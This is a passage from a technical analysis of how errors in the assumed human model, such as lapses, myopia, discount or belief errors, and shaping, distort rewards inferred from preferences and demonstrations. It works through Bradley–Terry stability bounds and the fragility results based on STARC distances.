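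If the human model is perfect, K(θ*) = 0, and a bound without O would imply that the learner recovers θ* exactly from any record. That can be true only if we assume there is no sampling error. For example, with a one-feature Bradley–Terry question and θ* = 2, the estimate of θ* still has a standard error of about 0.3 after a hundred answers from a person who fits the model perfectly.

### A person who answers at random one time in ten

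*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained agents on people's comparisons of short movie clips, assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random. Suppose people really do lapse this often, but the learner fits a plain Bradley–Terry model. If A exceeds B by one unit of a single feature, the true probability of picking A is

0.9 · σ(θ*) + 0.05,

and with unlimited answers the learner infers the θ̃ for which σ(θ̃) equals this probability.

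| θ* | Bradley–Terry probability of A | True probability of A | θ̃ | Error | K(θ*) | c | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.0013 | 0.197 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.843 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 0.0064 | 0.105 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.944 | 2.82 | 2.18 | 0.071 | 0.0066 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 2.94 | 7.06 | 0.30 | 0.000045 | 115 |

The same lapse rate has little effect on the inferred reward at θ* = 1 but makes it far too small at θ* = 10. At θ* = 5, an attentive person would pick B less than 1% of the time, but lapses raise this to almost 6%. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for lapses, so the learner can fit the extra choices of B only by inferring a smaller reward. However strongly the person prefers A, they pick it at most 95% of the time, so the inferred reward θ̃ never exceeds ln 19 ≈ 2.94.

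The bound is close to the true error in the first two rows and far above it in the last. It uses the smallest curvature between θ̃ and θ*, which is at θ*. At θ* = 5 this curvature is 0.0066, but at the fitted value of 2.82 it is 0.053, eight times as large. Saturation therefore increases the actual error and also loosens the bound.

At θ* = 2, the overfitting term 1/(2n) falls below K(θ*) after about 80 answers. From then on, most of the bound comes from the human model's omission of lapses, so the designer would gain more from improving that model than from collecting more answers.

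In each row, the Bradley–Terry model fits the choice probability exactly, so no test of fit could reveal the lapses without a second question. Suppose θ* = 2 and half the questions now offer three units of the feature instead of one. The person picks A in about 84.3% of the one-unit questions and 94.8% of the three-unit questions. Fitting each set separately gives θ = 1.68 and θ = 0.97. Fitting them together gives θ = 1.19, which predicts 76.7% and 97.3%. The mismatch shows that the model is wrong, but the joint estimate is further from θ* than the one-unit estimate, because the three-unit choices are more lopsided and lapses distort lopsided choices most.

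Adding the lapse rate to the assumed model would remove the bias if the rate were right, but the likelihood would no longer be log-concave, as the section on careless answers explains.

### Reading the bound

The bound is on the squared error, so the bound on the error itself scales with the square root of the KL divergence, and halving it requires cutting the KL divergence to a quarter. For small mistakes, the KL divergence is proportional to the square of the error in the choice probabilities, so roughly halving that error is enough. At θ* = 2, for example, lowering the lapse rate from 10% to 5% cuts K(θ*) from 0.0064 to 0.0017 and the reward error from 0.32 to 0.17. Hong and colleagues describe the reward error as bounded linearly in the error of the human model because they measure the first by squared distance and the second by KL divergence.

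A large KL divergence does not imply a large reward error. A person who is indifferent between A and B has θ* = 0, but may still pick whichever option is on the left 88% of the time. If each option appears on the left equally often, the learner correctly infers θ̃ = 0, even though K(θ*) is about 0.33. The bound (2/c)·K(θ*) allows an error of 1.6. The sharper version, which subtracts K(θ̃), gives exactly zero because K(θ̃) = K(θ*). A habit like this distorts the inferred reward only if changing θ can partly reproduce its effect on the choices.

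Requiring curvature along the whole line to θ* is awkward because the learner does not know where θ* is. Curvature near θ̃ is enough if the human model is good. Suppose ℓ is convex everywhere and has curvature of at least c within a distance r of θ̃. The loss then rises by at least cr²/2 at distance r and, by convexity, stays at least that high farther out. So if K(θ*) is below cr²/2, θ* must lie within r of θ̃. *The Missing Coefficients* uses the same step, from a bounded region to everything outside it, to prove that the posterior concentrates.

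For the learner that inferred 1.68, the smallest curvature within r = 0.5 of that value is 0.091, so the threshold is 0.011. If separate experiments have shown that K(θ*) is at most 0.0064, the learner can conclude that θ* lies between 1.18 and 2.18.

### When the fitted reward reverses a preference

Even with a bound on distance, the fitted reward can rank options in the wrong order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which the majority favors the better option in every comparison, but the fitted reward misranks two options. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true reward difference times an attention multiplier, plus a term for default habits. The multiplier is low when the difference is hard to notice. A person may care a great deal about factual errors but still choose near 50–50 when an error is subtle, because they don't notice it.

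Suppose three options, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People pay close attention when they compare B with C and little otherwise, so the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C, and 2 for B over C. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model has a unique best fit, with rewards of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fit wrongly ranks B above A because B beats C by a wide margin, while A beats both B and C only narrowly.

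To compare this with the bound, we shift both sets of rewards to sum to zero, which makes the distance between them 0.88. Here K(θ*) is 0.12 and c is 0.105, so the bound is 1.52. Reversing two options whose true rewards differ by g requires a distance of at least g/√2, which is 0.71 for A and B, so the bound doesn't rule out reversing them. The inferred order of two options is guaranteed to be correct if K(θ*) is less than cg²/4. For A and B this threshold is 0.026, and K(θ*) is almost five times as large.

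Xing also proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate rewards, attention and defaults. For any set of rewards and any attention multipliers, some set of default habits reproduces the data exactly, so a richer reward model or more data of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity. Votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the responses of two chatbots, have a larger cyclic component than sampling noise would produce. Uneven attention would produce such cycles, but so could other causes, such as differences in taste among voters.

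### Myopia and mistaken beliefs

Hong and colleagues apply Theorem 3 to two systematic human biases in demonstrations, deriving a corollary for each. The first is myopia, where a person discounts later rewards more steeply than the model assumes. The second is a wrong belief about the dynamics, meaning how actions lead to new states. Each corollary bounds the reward error in terms of the size of the bias.

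Suppose a person makes Boltzmann choices but uses the wrong action values, each within Δ of the model's. The KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's is then at most Δ²/2. With strong log-concavity, the distance between θ̃ and θ* is at most Δ/√c.

How large Δ can be depends on how far ahead people plan. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and R.

- If the person's discount factor is γ and the model's is γ̃, the values differ by at most R·|1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ̃)|. With γ = 0.9 and γ̃ = 0.95, this is 10R.
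- If the person's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most δ, the values differ by at most γδR/(1 − γ)². With δ = 0.01, this is 0.9R at γ = 0.9 and 99R at γ = 0.99.

The last figure is almost 100R, the largest total reward possible, so with a long horizon the corollary can allow a very large error even when the person's beliefs are nearly right. These figures are for the worst case, in which the mistakes at every step push the values in the same direction.

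Suppose a myopic person chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of θ after five steps. The model assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and values the later reward at 0.59θ, but the person's discount factor is 0.8, so they value it at 0.33θ. If the true value is θ* = 5, the person waits 65% of the time, whereas the model would predict 88% at the same θ. The learner infers θ̃ = 2.77, an error of 2.23, which is within the bound of 2.93. The model still fits the choices perfectly, because a patient person who cared less about the later reward would choose the same way. Varying the delay would separate the two explanations, since the learner would infer 4.44 from a one-step delay and 2.77 from a five-step delay.

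Mistaken beliefs can shrink the inferred reward in the same way. If a traveler thinks a route succeeds half the time when it succeeds 80% of the time, and the alternative has a fixed known value, the learner will infer five-eighths of the true reward for the destination.

Both examples have linear action values, so their likelihoods are log-concave. Longer plans do not always meet this condition, as in the gridworld example. The corollaries apply only if the fitted model has the required curvature.

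People who are still learning a task raise a related problem, which Hong and colleagues also tested. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies it theoretically. Assuming that the person has no regret, meaning that their average reward eventually matches that of the best fixed strategy, does not guarantee an accurate inferred reward, because such a person can reveal nothing about how they rank the inferior options. Under Boltzmann choice, the person still chooses inferior options with higher values more often, which allows a bound on the largest reward error that depends on how often they visited each state. But the paper notes that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the action values exactly, which a learner does not.

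### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether a more accurate human model leads to a more accurate inferred reward when the model's errors are not chosen to cause harm. They used three gridworlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. With simulated demonstrators, the experimenter knows the true reward and the true choice rule, and so can measure both sides of the bound.

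A policy cloned from 10 people served as the human data. Cloning trains a model to imitate recorded actions. The cloned policy is useful because calculating a KL divergence requires the probability of every action in a state, and a demonstration shows only the action the person took.

In both the discrete and the continuous tasks, a human model closer to the true behavior gave a more accurate reward, which supports the theory. This is evidence that the harmful perturbations of Theorem 2 are not typical of ordinary biases. The evidence from real people is less direct, because a cloned policy is itself a model and can smooth over the irregularities that the test should detect. Combining 10 people in one policy also hides differences between them.

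The rewards in these experiments had only one unknown parameter. This is an easy case because every informative answer adds curvature along that parameter. With two parameters, a small bias can fall in a direction that the questions barely cover.

Suppose half the questions have a feature difference of (1, 0.1) and half have (1, −0.1), and the true weights are (1, 0). A person who follows the Bradley–Terry model would pick the first option 73% of the time in both kinds of question. Suppose a bias changes these figures to 75% and 71%. The learner then infers weights of (1, 1), so a feature the person doesn't care about appears to matter as much as the one they care about. If only the first weight were unknown and a bias raised the figure to 75% in every question, the learner would infer 1.1 instead of 1. The same shift of two percentage points causes ten times the error in the two-parameter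 case because the coverage of the second weight is only 0.01.

### Errors about hidden states

The choice formula can be correct while its inputs are wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that cannot see the state on which the reward depends. An assistant, for example, sees what a user types but not the user's goals or understanding. The learner keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The updates use a learned model of how states change and what observations they produce, so errors in that model make the beliefs wrong.

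The reward is linear in features of the hidden state and action, so the learner represents a trajectory by its expected features under beliefs about the hidden state. People's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with features computed from correct beliefs, but the learner fits that model with features computed from its own beliefs.

Zolnouri and Cayci follow the error in stages. The first question is whether belief errors build up over time. They prove that after t steps the expected belief error is at most (1 − α^t)/(1 − α) times a one-step error, which is proportional to the error in the learned model. If α = 0.5, the total never exceeds twice the one-step error. The guarantee requires

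α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1,

where κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between their observation distributions. When some observations nearly identify the state, κ_Φ is close to zero and κ_P must exceed about three-quarters. The environment then has to forget its previous state almost completely at every step. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

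In the next stage, belief errors distort the features. Let ε be the average belief error over a trajectory of T steps, measured as the largest error in the probability of any event. If the features of one step have length at most B, the feature difference in a comparison is off by at most 4TBε. Their main theorem then bounds the reward error by the sum of three terms:

1. a statistical term, which shrinks as 1/√N with N comparisons;
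2. a belief term, which comes from the distorted features;
3. a regularization term, which the proof introduces to handle directions with poor coverage.

More comparisons reduce only the first. The other two shrink like √ε as the beliefs improve, so halving them requires beliefs about four times as accurate.

When the questions cover every direction, the unlimited-data bound gives a faster rate. If the features in each comparison are off by at most η, the log-odds at θ* are off by at most η‖θ*‖, so K(θ*) is at most (η‖θ*‖)²/8. The reward error is then at most η‖θ*‖/(2√c), which is proportional to ε instead of √ε. The theorem's rate is slower because it also allows for poor coverage, which requires regularization that grows with the belief error.

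A test of the last stage used synthetic data with 20 hidden states, 5 actions, 5 reward features and trajectories of 10 steps. The belief error was set directly at five levels from 0.05 to 0.30, and the number of comparisons was varied from 10 to 50,000. Over 100 trials at each setting, the median error in the inferred reward fell as the number of comparisons grew. For a given number of comparisons, it was generally larger when the belief error was larger.

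The measured errors stayed below the theoretical bound, but this was not a demanding test. Even at the smallest belief error, the two terms that more data cannot reduce add up to about 8, while the restrictions on the parameters and features limit the error to about 4 in the same units. Under these settings, the belief error would have to fall to about 0.01 before the theorem could improve on that limit. The unlimited-data bound does better if coverage is good. For example, with a belief error of 0.05 and a coverage of 0.2, it limits the distance between θ̃ and θ* to about 0.55, while the restrictions alone allow 1.8.

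The theorem's units also make the effect of coverage hard to see, because they give little weight to directions the questions rarely vary. If the questions never vary a direction, converting the bound to ordinary distance makes the regularization term in that direction twice the largest allowed length of θ. No two allowed parameters can be farther apart than that, so the theorem gives no information about that direction, however accurate the beliefs are.

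## Why another analysis finds reward inference fragile

Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues, finding that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The two analyses are compatible because they use different measures of distance between rewards and allow different sets of rewards.

### A worst-case definition of robustness

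Skalse and Abate define a behavioral model as a function f that turns a reward R into a policy. The learner assumes f, but a person with true reward R* follows a different function g, so the learner observes the policy g(R*). It infers a reward R̃ for which f(R̃) = g(R*). There is no sampling error, because the learner observes the whole policy.

The model f is ε-robust to g if four conditions hold:

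1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε, so any reward the learner infers is close to the true one.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance is also at most ε, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
3. The model f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the learner never sees behavior that its model rules out.
4. The functions f and g are different.

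These conditions must hold for every reward in the allowed set, so a single badly matched pair violates them, however unlikely that pair is. Skalse and Abate note that applying the definition only to rewards people are likely to have can give a probabilistic guarantee, provided the learner also favors those rewards.

### The STARC distance

Any reward ranks policies by the expected total reward they earn. Three kinds of change to a reward leave this ranking as it was:

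- **Potential shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. It moves reward earlier or later, with an adjustment that discounting exactly cancels.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.
- **Scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive constant.

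Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds a family of distances on this result. Skalse and Abate use a version that first replaces each reward with the shortest one, in Euclidean length, that shaping and redistribution can produce from it. This is the canonical reward, and its length is the canonical size. The STARC distance between two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between their canonical rewards after both are rescaled to length 1. It equals the sine of half the angle between the canonical rewards, so it is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Under this formula, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of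 60 degrees and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, although Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal.

The STARC distance reflects how much true reward can be lost by acting on the wrong reward. Suppose a designer replaces one policy with another that the inferred reward rates at least as highly. The loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For some replacement, it is at least a smaller constant times that distance. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found that a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD.

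Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimate for two rewards with identical rankings was about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimate for two opposite rewards was 1.71.

### Small changes in behavior

Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 3 that no continuous model is robust to small changes in the policy if the allowed set contains every reward of some fixed length. A model is continuous if a small change in the reward causes only a small change in the policy. The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

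The proof uses two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders but produce almost the same behavior. The hypothetical people in the proof follow the model exactly, except that those with either reward behave as if they had the other. This swap hardly changes their behavior, but it makes the learner infer a reward opposite to their true one.

The simplest such pair is εR and −εR, where ε is tiny. People with either reward choose almost at random. Skalse and Abate are not too concerned by this pair alone, since few people have rewards so close to zero. But requiring rewards to have a minimum length doesn't exclude the problem, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards makes them long without affecting behavior. For example, if the first of two routes is better by 0.02 under one reward and worse by 0.02 under the other, a person takes it 50.5% of the time with the first reward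 and 49.5% with the second, however long the rewards are.

If canonical sizes must lie between two positive limits, rewards that are far apart cannot produce arbitrarily similar policies, because Boltzmann behavior determines the canonical reward. For example, someone who takes the first route 73% of the time would have to change their behavior by 46 percentage points to look like someone with the opposite preference. The theorem therefore depends on including people who are almost indifferent between all policies.

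### A small discount error and a large shaping term

Errors in the discount factor can disrupt reward inference even when preferences are clear. Suppose a traveler can go straight from the start to the end for a reward of 0, or take a detour through a middle state. The detour's first leg has reward u and its second has reward v, so it is worth u + γv, where γ is the discount factor. A Boltzmann-rational traveler takes the detour with probability σ(u + γv). The traveler's discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes 0.89.

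Before shaping, u = 1 and v = 0. Shaping raises v by x and lowers u by 0.9x. The detour is still worth 1 to the traveler, who takes it 73% of the time whatever x is. At a discount factor of 0.89, the same shaped reward makes the detour worth 1 − 0.01x.

| Shaping x | u | v | Worth of detour at 0.90 | Worth of detour at 0.89 | Learner's prediction at the true reward | K(θ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
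| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0 |
| 10 | −8 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 71% | 0.001 |
| 100 | −89 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.11 |
| 200 | −179 | 200 | 1 | −1 | 27% | 0.46 |

The learner sees the traveler take the detour 73% of the time and infers a reward that makes it worth 1 at a discount factor of 0.89. In the last row, the true reward makes the detour worth −1 at that discount factor. Since the traveler makes only one real decision, the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1, the largest possible.

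Comparing the rewards at the traveler's own discount factor doesn't reliably help. Every pair with u + 0.89v = 1 fits the behavior perfectly, including (1, 0) and (179, −200). At a discount factor of 0.90, (1, 0) still favors the detour, but (179, −200) makes it worth −1.

Theorem 4 generalizes the example to any behavioral model that shaping leaves unchanged, and to any environment where actions affect the next state. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, whichever discount factor one uses to compare the rewards. The proof takes a reward that consists only of shaping at one discount factor and compares it with its negative. The two produce identical behavior but rank policies in opposite orders at any other discount factor. If the comparison uses the learner's discount factor, two people with opposite rewards can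 behave identically, and even a learner with the correct model could not tell them apart, so part of the fragility comes from missing information rather than from the error in the model.

A smaller discount error requires more shaping to reverse the preference. In the example, x must exceed 100 for an error of 0.01, but only 10 for an error of 0.1. Skalse and Abate cite research in which estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so an error of 0.1 is plausible. Large early losses that nearly cancel large later benefits are also common, as when someone decides whether to study for a degree.

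Theorem 5 gives the same result for errors in the dynamics, using redistribution in place of shaping. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 100 or −98 with equal probability, so its expected reward is 1. A learner that puts the probability of the good outcome at 49% calculates an expected reward of −0.98. Skalse and Abate also give a gridworld example with two floors. On the slippery floor, a step to the right goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability. On the other floor, every step goes as intended. A reward of 1 for each of the three outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. The two rewards therefore produce the same behavior on the slippery floor, but on the other floor the first favors stepping right and the second penalizes it.

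An error of 0.01 in the discount factor is small, but K(θ*) in the table shows that it can greatly change predicted behavior. Hong and colleagues assume bounded rewards, and their corollary on myopia multiplies the discount error by the largest reward. If v lies between −10 and 10, the error in the example changes the worth of the detour by at most 0.1, too little to reverse a preference of 1.

### Why a wrong temperature is harmless

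A wrong noise level in the Boltzmann model has no such effect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person with a different noise level behaves exactly like someone with the assumed noise level and a rescaled reward. The learner can therefore fit the behavior perfectly if it allows rewards of the required size. In the earlier example, the person chose with probability σ(r/2), and the learner inferred half the true reward. This is a large Euclidean error, but the STARC distance is 0 because halving every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The error would still matter if a designer weighed the inferred reward against a cost in fixed units.

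*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is the only kind of error the Boltzmann model tolerates if the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly. If the inferred reward only has to identify the optimal policies, the person may follow any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. For example, someone who takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random meets this condition. This result requires a set of rewards rich enough to reproduce the observed policy exactly, whereas the curvature in the stability bound usually requires a restricted set.

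### Three objections to the stability bound

Skalse and Abate object to the Euclidean distance that Hong and colleagues use, because it can be tiny between rewards that rank policies in opposite orders, such as εR and −εR for small ε. It can also be huge between R and a large multiple of R, which rank policies identically.

One reply is to compare the Euclidean error with the canonical size of the true reward. The extended analysis by Skalse and Abate implies that if the error is a tenth of the canonical size, the STARC distance is at most 0.05. For linear rewards, this error is at most a fixed multiple of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖, so the stability bound also limits the STARC distance for people whose preferences are not too weak.

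Hong and colleagues chose a distance between parameters because designers often do not know which environment they will use the reward in. The STARC distance depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, so two rewards can be close in one environment and far apart in another. Hong and colleagues add that some environments amplify small disagreements between rewards, and conclude that they cannot bound performance without knowing the environment.

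This concession is larger than necessary for linear rewards. If feature vectors have length at most L, the true and inferred rewards differ by at most L‖θ̃ − θ*‖ at each step. A policy that is optimal for the inferred reward then loses at most 2L‖θ̃ − θ*‖/(1 − γ) in total true reward under any dynamics. This bounds the absolute loss, whereas the STARC distance tracks the loss relative to what is at stake. Which kind of loss matters depends on why a person chooses almost at random. If they hardly care, they lose little when εR is confused with −εR. If they care a lot but are not paying attention, the relative loss is the better measure.

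Another objection is that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems do not have. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong, but treat identifiability as separate from errors in the human model. Their positive result doesn't need to assume uniqueness separately, because a loss with curvature of at least c > 0 in every direction has only one minimum.

When some directions are flat, one can apply the bound to the part of the reward that affects behavior under the learner's model. In the last row of the table, only the component of (u, v) along (1, 0.89) affects the learner's predictions. The error in that component is 1.49, which is within the bound of 1.62. The bound does not limit the error in the other component, which may affect behavior in a new environment.

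Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity "a rather opaque condition that is left mostly unexamined". Hong and colleagues do examine it a little, giving the gridworld counterexample and reporting that many natural biases still satisfy the condition in their experiments. But they state it separately for every action in every state, and a choice between two options with linear rewards cannot satisfy that version when θ has more than one component. Their bound needs only the average loss to be curved. For comparisons, a designer can check this from the link function, the range of reward differences and the coverage. The condition is harder to check for demonstrations, and it always fails if the learner allows every possible reward.

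### Flat directions and the choice of reward class

Because potential shaping doesn't change behavior, the likelihood is flat along every shaping direction. That makes c = 0, so the bound (2/c)·K(θ*) does not limit the error. The stability theorem and the fragility theorems can therefore both hold. In the traveler example, the likelihood is flat along the infinite line u + 0.89v = 1.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data from the same environment can remove these directions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behavior also does not determine the rewards for states and actions that the person never visits.

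A prior or a normalization rule can still select a single reward. With unlimited data and a very weak ridge penalty, the learner in the example would infer u ≈ 0.56 and v ≈ 0.50, whether the true values were (1, 0) or (−179, 200). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under the maximum entropy model, any policy that gives every action positive probability has a reward that explains it. If the person does not follow that model, the reward selected by normalization may not be theirs.

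Reward inference is stable again if the learner allows only rewards that do not differ from one another by shaping or redistribution. Requiring rewards to depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution but not shaping. According to the lecture note, if rewards depend only on the state, behavior determines them up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant potential, the expected shaping term differs between actions in at least one state. Even then, c is positive but very small if some allowed rewards differ almost entirely by shaping.

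Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards, but warn that the set must contain the true reward. Suppose the learner assumes that v = 5 and infers only u. The likelihood is now curved in u. If v is 5, the traveler's behavior implies that u = −3.5, and the learner infers −3.45 despite its wrong discount factor. The stability bound and the actual error are both about 0.05.

If the true values are instead u = −179 and v = 200, the traveler behaves the same way and the learner again infers −3.45. The fit is perfect and the curvature is the same, but the inferred reward is wrong by more than 175. Suppose the traveler is in the middle state and can leave for a reward of 10 instead of continuing to the end. The learner would advise leaving because it values the second leg at 5, although the traveler values it at 200.

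## Careless answers and wrong assumptions about noise

People who answer many questions sometimes answer one without attending to it. Perception researchers call this a lapse and measure it with questions so easy that attentive people almost never miss them. Someone who lapses on a two-choice question still guesses right half the time, so accuracy on the easiest questions levels off at 100% minus half the lapse rate, as *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains. In a study of people recognizing objects in images, *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, accuracy on easy tasks peaked at about 95%, which implies a lapse rate of about 10%. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* assumes a lapse rate of 2% for its detection tasks.

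Preferences have no correct answers to check against, so researchers look at whether people answer consistently. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. When they had first called a response only "slightly better", they repeated the choice in 17 of 29 cases. The researchers also discarded 151 of the study's 972 main judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that the same annotator gave to pairs of similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on over half of these pairs.

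An annotator can be inconsistent without being careless. One who picks the same response with probability 0.8 each time will agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. That could be an attentive person who follows the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of 1.39, or someone who is sure of their preference but lapses into answering at random 40% of the time. The same doubt applies to the error rates in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), which estimates that 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer are wrong, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. If lapses alone caused the 48% figure, annotators would have ignored the options 96% of the time. Many of the flagged labels are more likely to be close calls or real disagreements, and according to the paper, error rates can be expected to vary from item to item.

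### Why a lapse likelihood is not log-concave

Suppose a person lapses with probability ε and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. If x is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the other, the likelihood of the answer is

L(x) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)σ(x).

L never falls below ε/2, so log L is bounded below by log(ε/2). A concave function that is bounded below on the whole line must be constant. To see why, suppose a concave function f takes different values at two points, and draw the straight line through them. Outside the interval between the two points, f can't rise above this line, and in one direction the line falls forever, so f has no lower bound. Since log L is bounded below and not constant, L is not log-concave for any ε between 0 and 1.

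We can also find where the concavity fails. With k = ln((2 − ε)/ε), the lapse likelihood can be written as

L(x) = (ε/2) · (1 + e^(x+k))/(1 + e^x),

and the second derivative of its logarithm is σ′(x + k) − σ′(x). This is positive whenever x is below −k/2. For ε = 10% the boundary is at x = −1.47, where the model gives the observed answer a probability of 22%. For ε = 2% it is at −2.30, where the probability is 10%. The log-likelihood is convex for any answer that the model considers less likely than that.

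A designer can therefore keep log-concavity by asking people to compare only options with similar rewards. With a 10% lapse rate, the likelihoods of both answers are log-concave as long as every reward difference stays between −1.47 and 1.47. In that range, an attentive person would choose either option between 19% and 81% of the time.

Outside that range, the likelihood can have several peaks. The likelihood of n answers is also at least (ε/2)^n at every θ, so its integral over all θ is infinite. With a flat prior over all θ, no amount of data therefore gives a proper posterior. A proper prior solves this problem but doesn't guarantee a single peak.

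### The pull of a surprising answer

Under a log-concave model, the log-likelihood is a concave function of the reward difference, so its slope never decreases as that difference falls. An answer that contradicts a reward difference of 10 must therefore influence the estimate at least as much as one that contradicts a difference of 2. The penalty for a contradicted answer must also grow without limit with the size of the difference. A model cannot be log-concave on the whole line if it caps this penalty, as lapse models do, or if it gives less weight to an answer as the answer becomes less believable.

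The table gives the slope of the log-likelihood when an answer goes against a reward difference of the stated size. In Thurstone's model, the difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of 1.

| Reward difference contradicted | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry with 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.37 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 5.19 | 0.11 |
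| 10 | 1.00 | 10.10 | 0.0008 |

The Bradley–Terry model is about as tolerant of careless answers as a log-concave model can be, because the pull of a single answer levels off at 1. Under the lapse model, an answer that goes against a reward difference of 10 is almost certainly a mistake, so it has almost no effect on the inferred rewards. Cauchy noise gives a similar result for the same reason.

### Keeping, fitting or correcting the model

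One option is to fit the plain Bradley–Terry model and accept the bias, which is small for close comparisons. When x is small, lapses multiply the log-odds of a choice by about 1 − ε, so a 10% lapse rate shrinks all the inferred differences by about 10% and leaves their order unchanged. As the earlier example with the same lapse rate showed, lopsided comparisons cause the serious errors, which is another reason to ask few of them.

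Perception researchers often estimate the lapse rate along with the other parameters. They can't separate the lapse rate from the reward difference using only one kind of question. If a person picks A in 84.3% of comparisons, the data fit a reward difference of 1.68 with no lapses, 2 with a 10% lapse rate, or 3 with a 24% rate. *Psychophysical measurements in children* describes catch trials, extra questions with an obvious answer. 400 catch trials give a standard error of about 2 percentage points when the lapse rate is 10%.

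Even a good estimate of the lapse rate from catch questions may not apply to the other questions. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* attributes lapses to people or animals trying out the option they currently believe is worse. If that is right, the lapse rate could depend on what is at stake. The paper also counts only errors that persist as the evidence becomes arbitrarily strong, because errors on the easiest available questions need not be lapses. With preferences, it is hard to know whether a catch question is easy enough.

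A third option is to correct the loss. A lapse rate of ε has the same effect as flipping a fraction q = ε/2 of the labels at random. Let ℓ(x) = −log σ(x) be the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for one answer. The corrected loss is

[(1 − q)ℓ(x) − qℓ(−x)]/(1 − 2q),

and its average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped label. Since ℓ(−x) = ℓ(x) + x, it simplifies to

ℓ(x) − x · q/(1 − 2q).

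The correction only adds a linear term to the Bradley–Terry loss, so the loss stays convex and its curvature doesn't change. With unlimited data and the right q, minimizing it recovers θ* without bias. In the 84.3% example, setting q = 5% gives a reward difference of 2.

This does not contradict the boundedness argument, because the corrected loss does not limit the influence of surprising answers. It slightly increases their influence, raising the maximum slope from 1 to 1.06. The correction works on average, by assuming that a certain share of answers is wrong without identifying which ones, so the designer has to know that share. If the designer assumes a lapse rate of 20% when the real one is 10%, the inferred difference is 2.56 instead of 2. And if a person happens to pick A in more than 95% of comparisons, the loss with q = 5% has no finite minimum unless a prior supplies one.

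### A bounded loss

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead gives up convexity to limit the effect of bad labels. Its Soft-TAC loss for one answer is 1 − tanh(αx), where x is the preferred trajectory's total reward minus the other's, and α sets the sensitivity. When α = 1/2, this equals 2σ(−x), twice the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer the person did not give. The loss never exceeds 2. The magnitude of its slope is 0.5 at x = 0 but only 0.013 at x = −5, where the person preferred the trajectory whose total reward is lower by 5.

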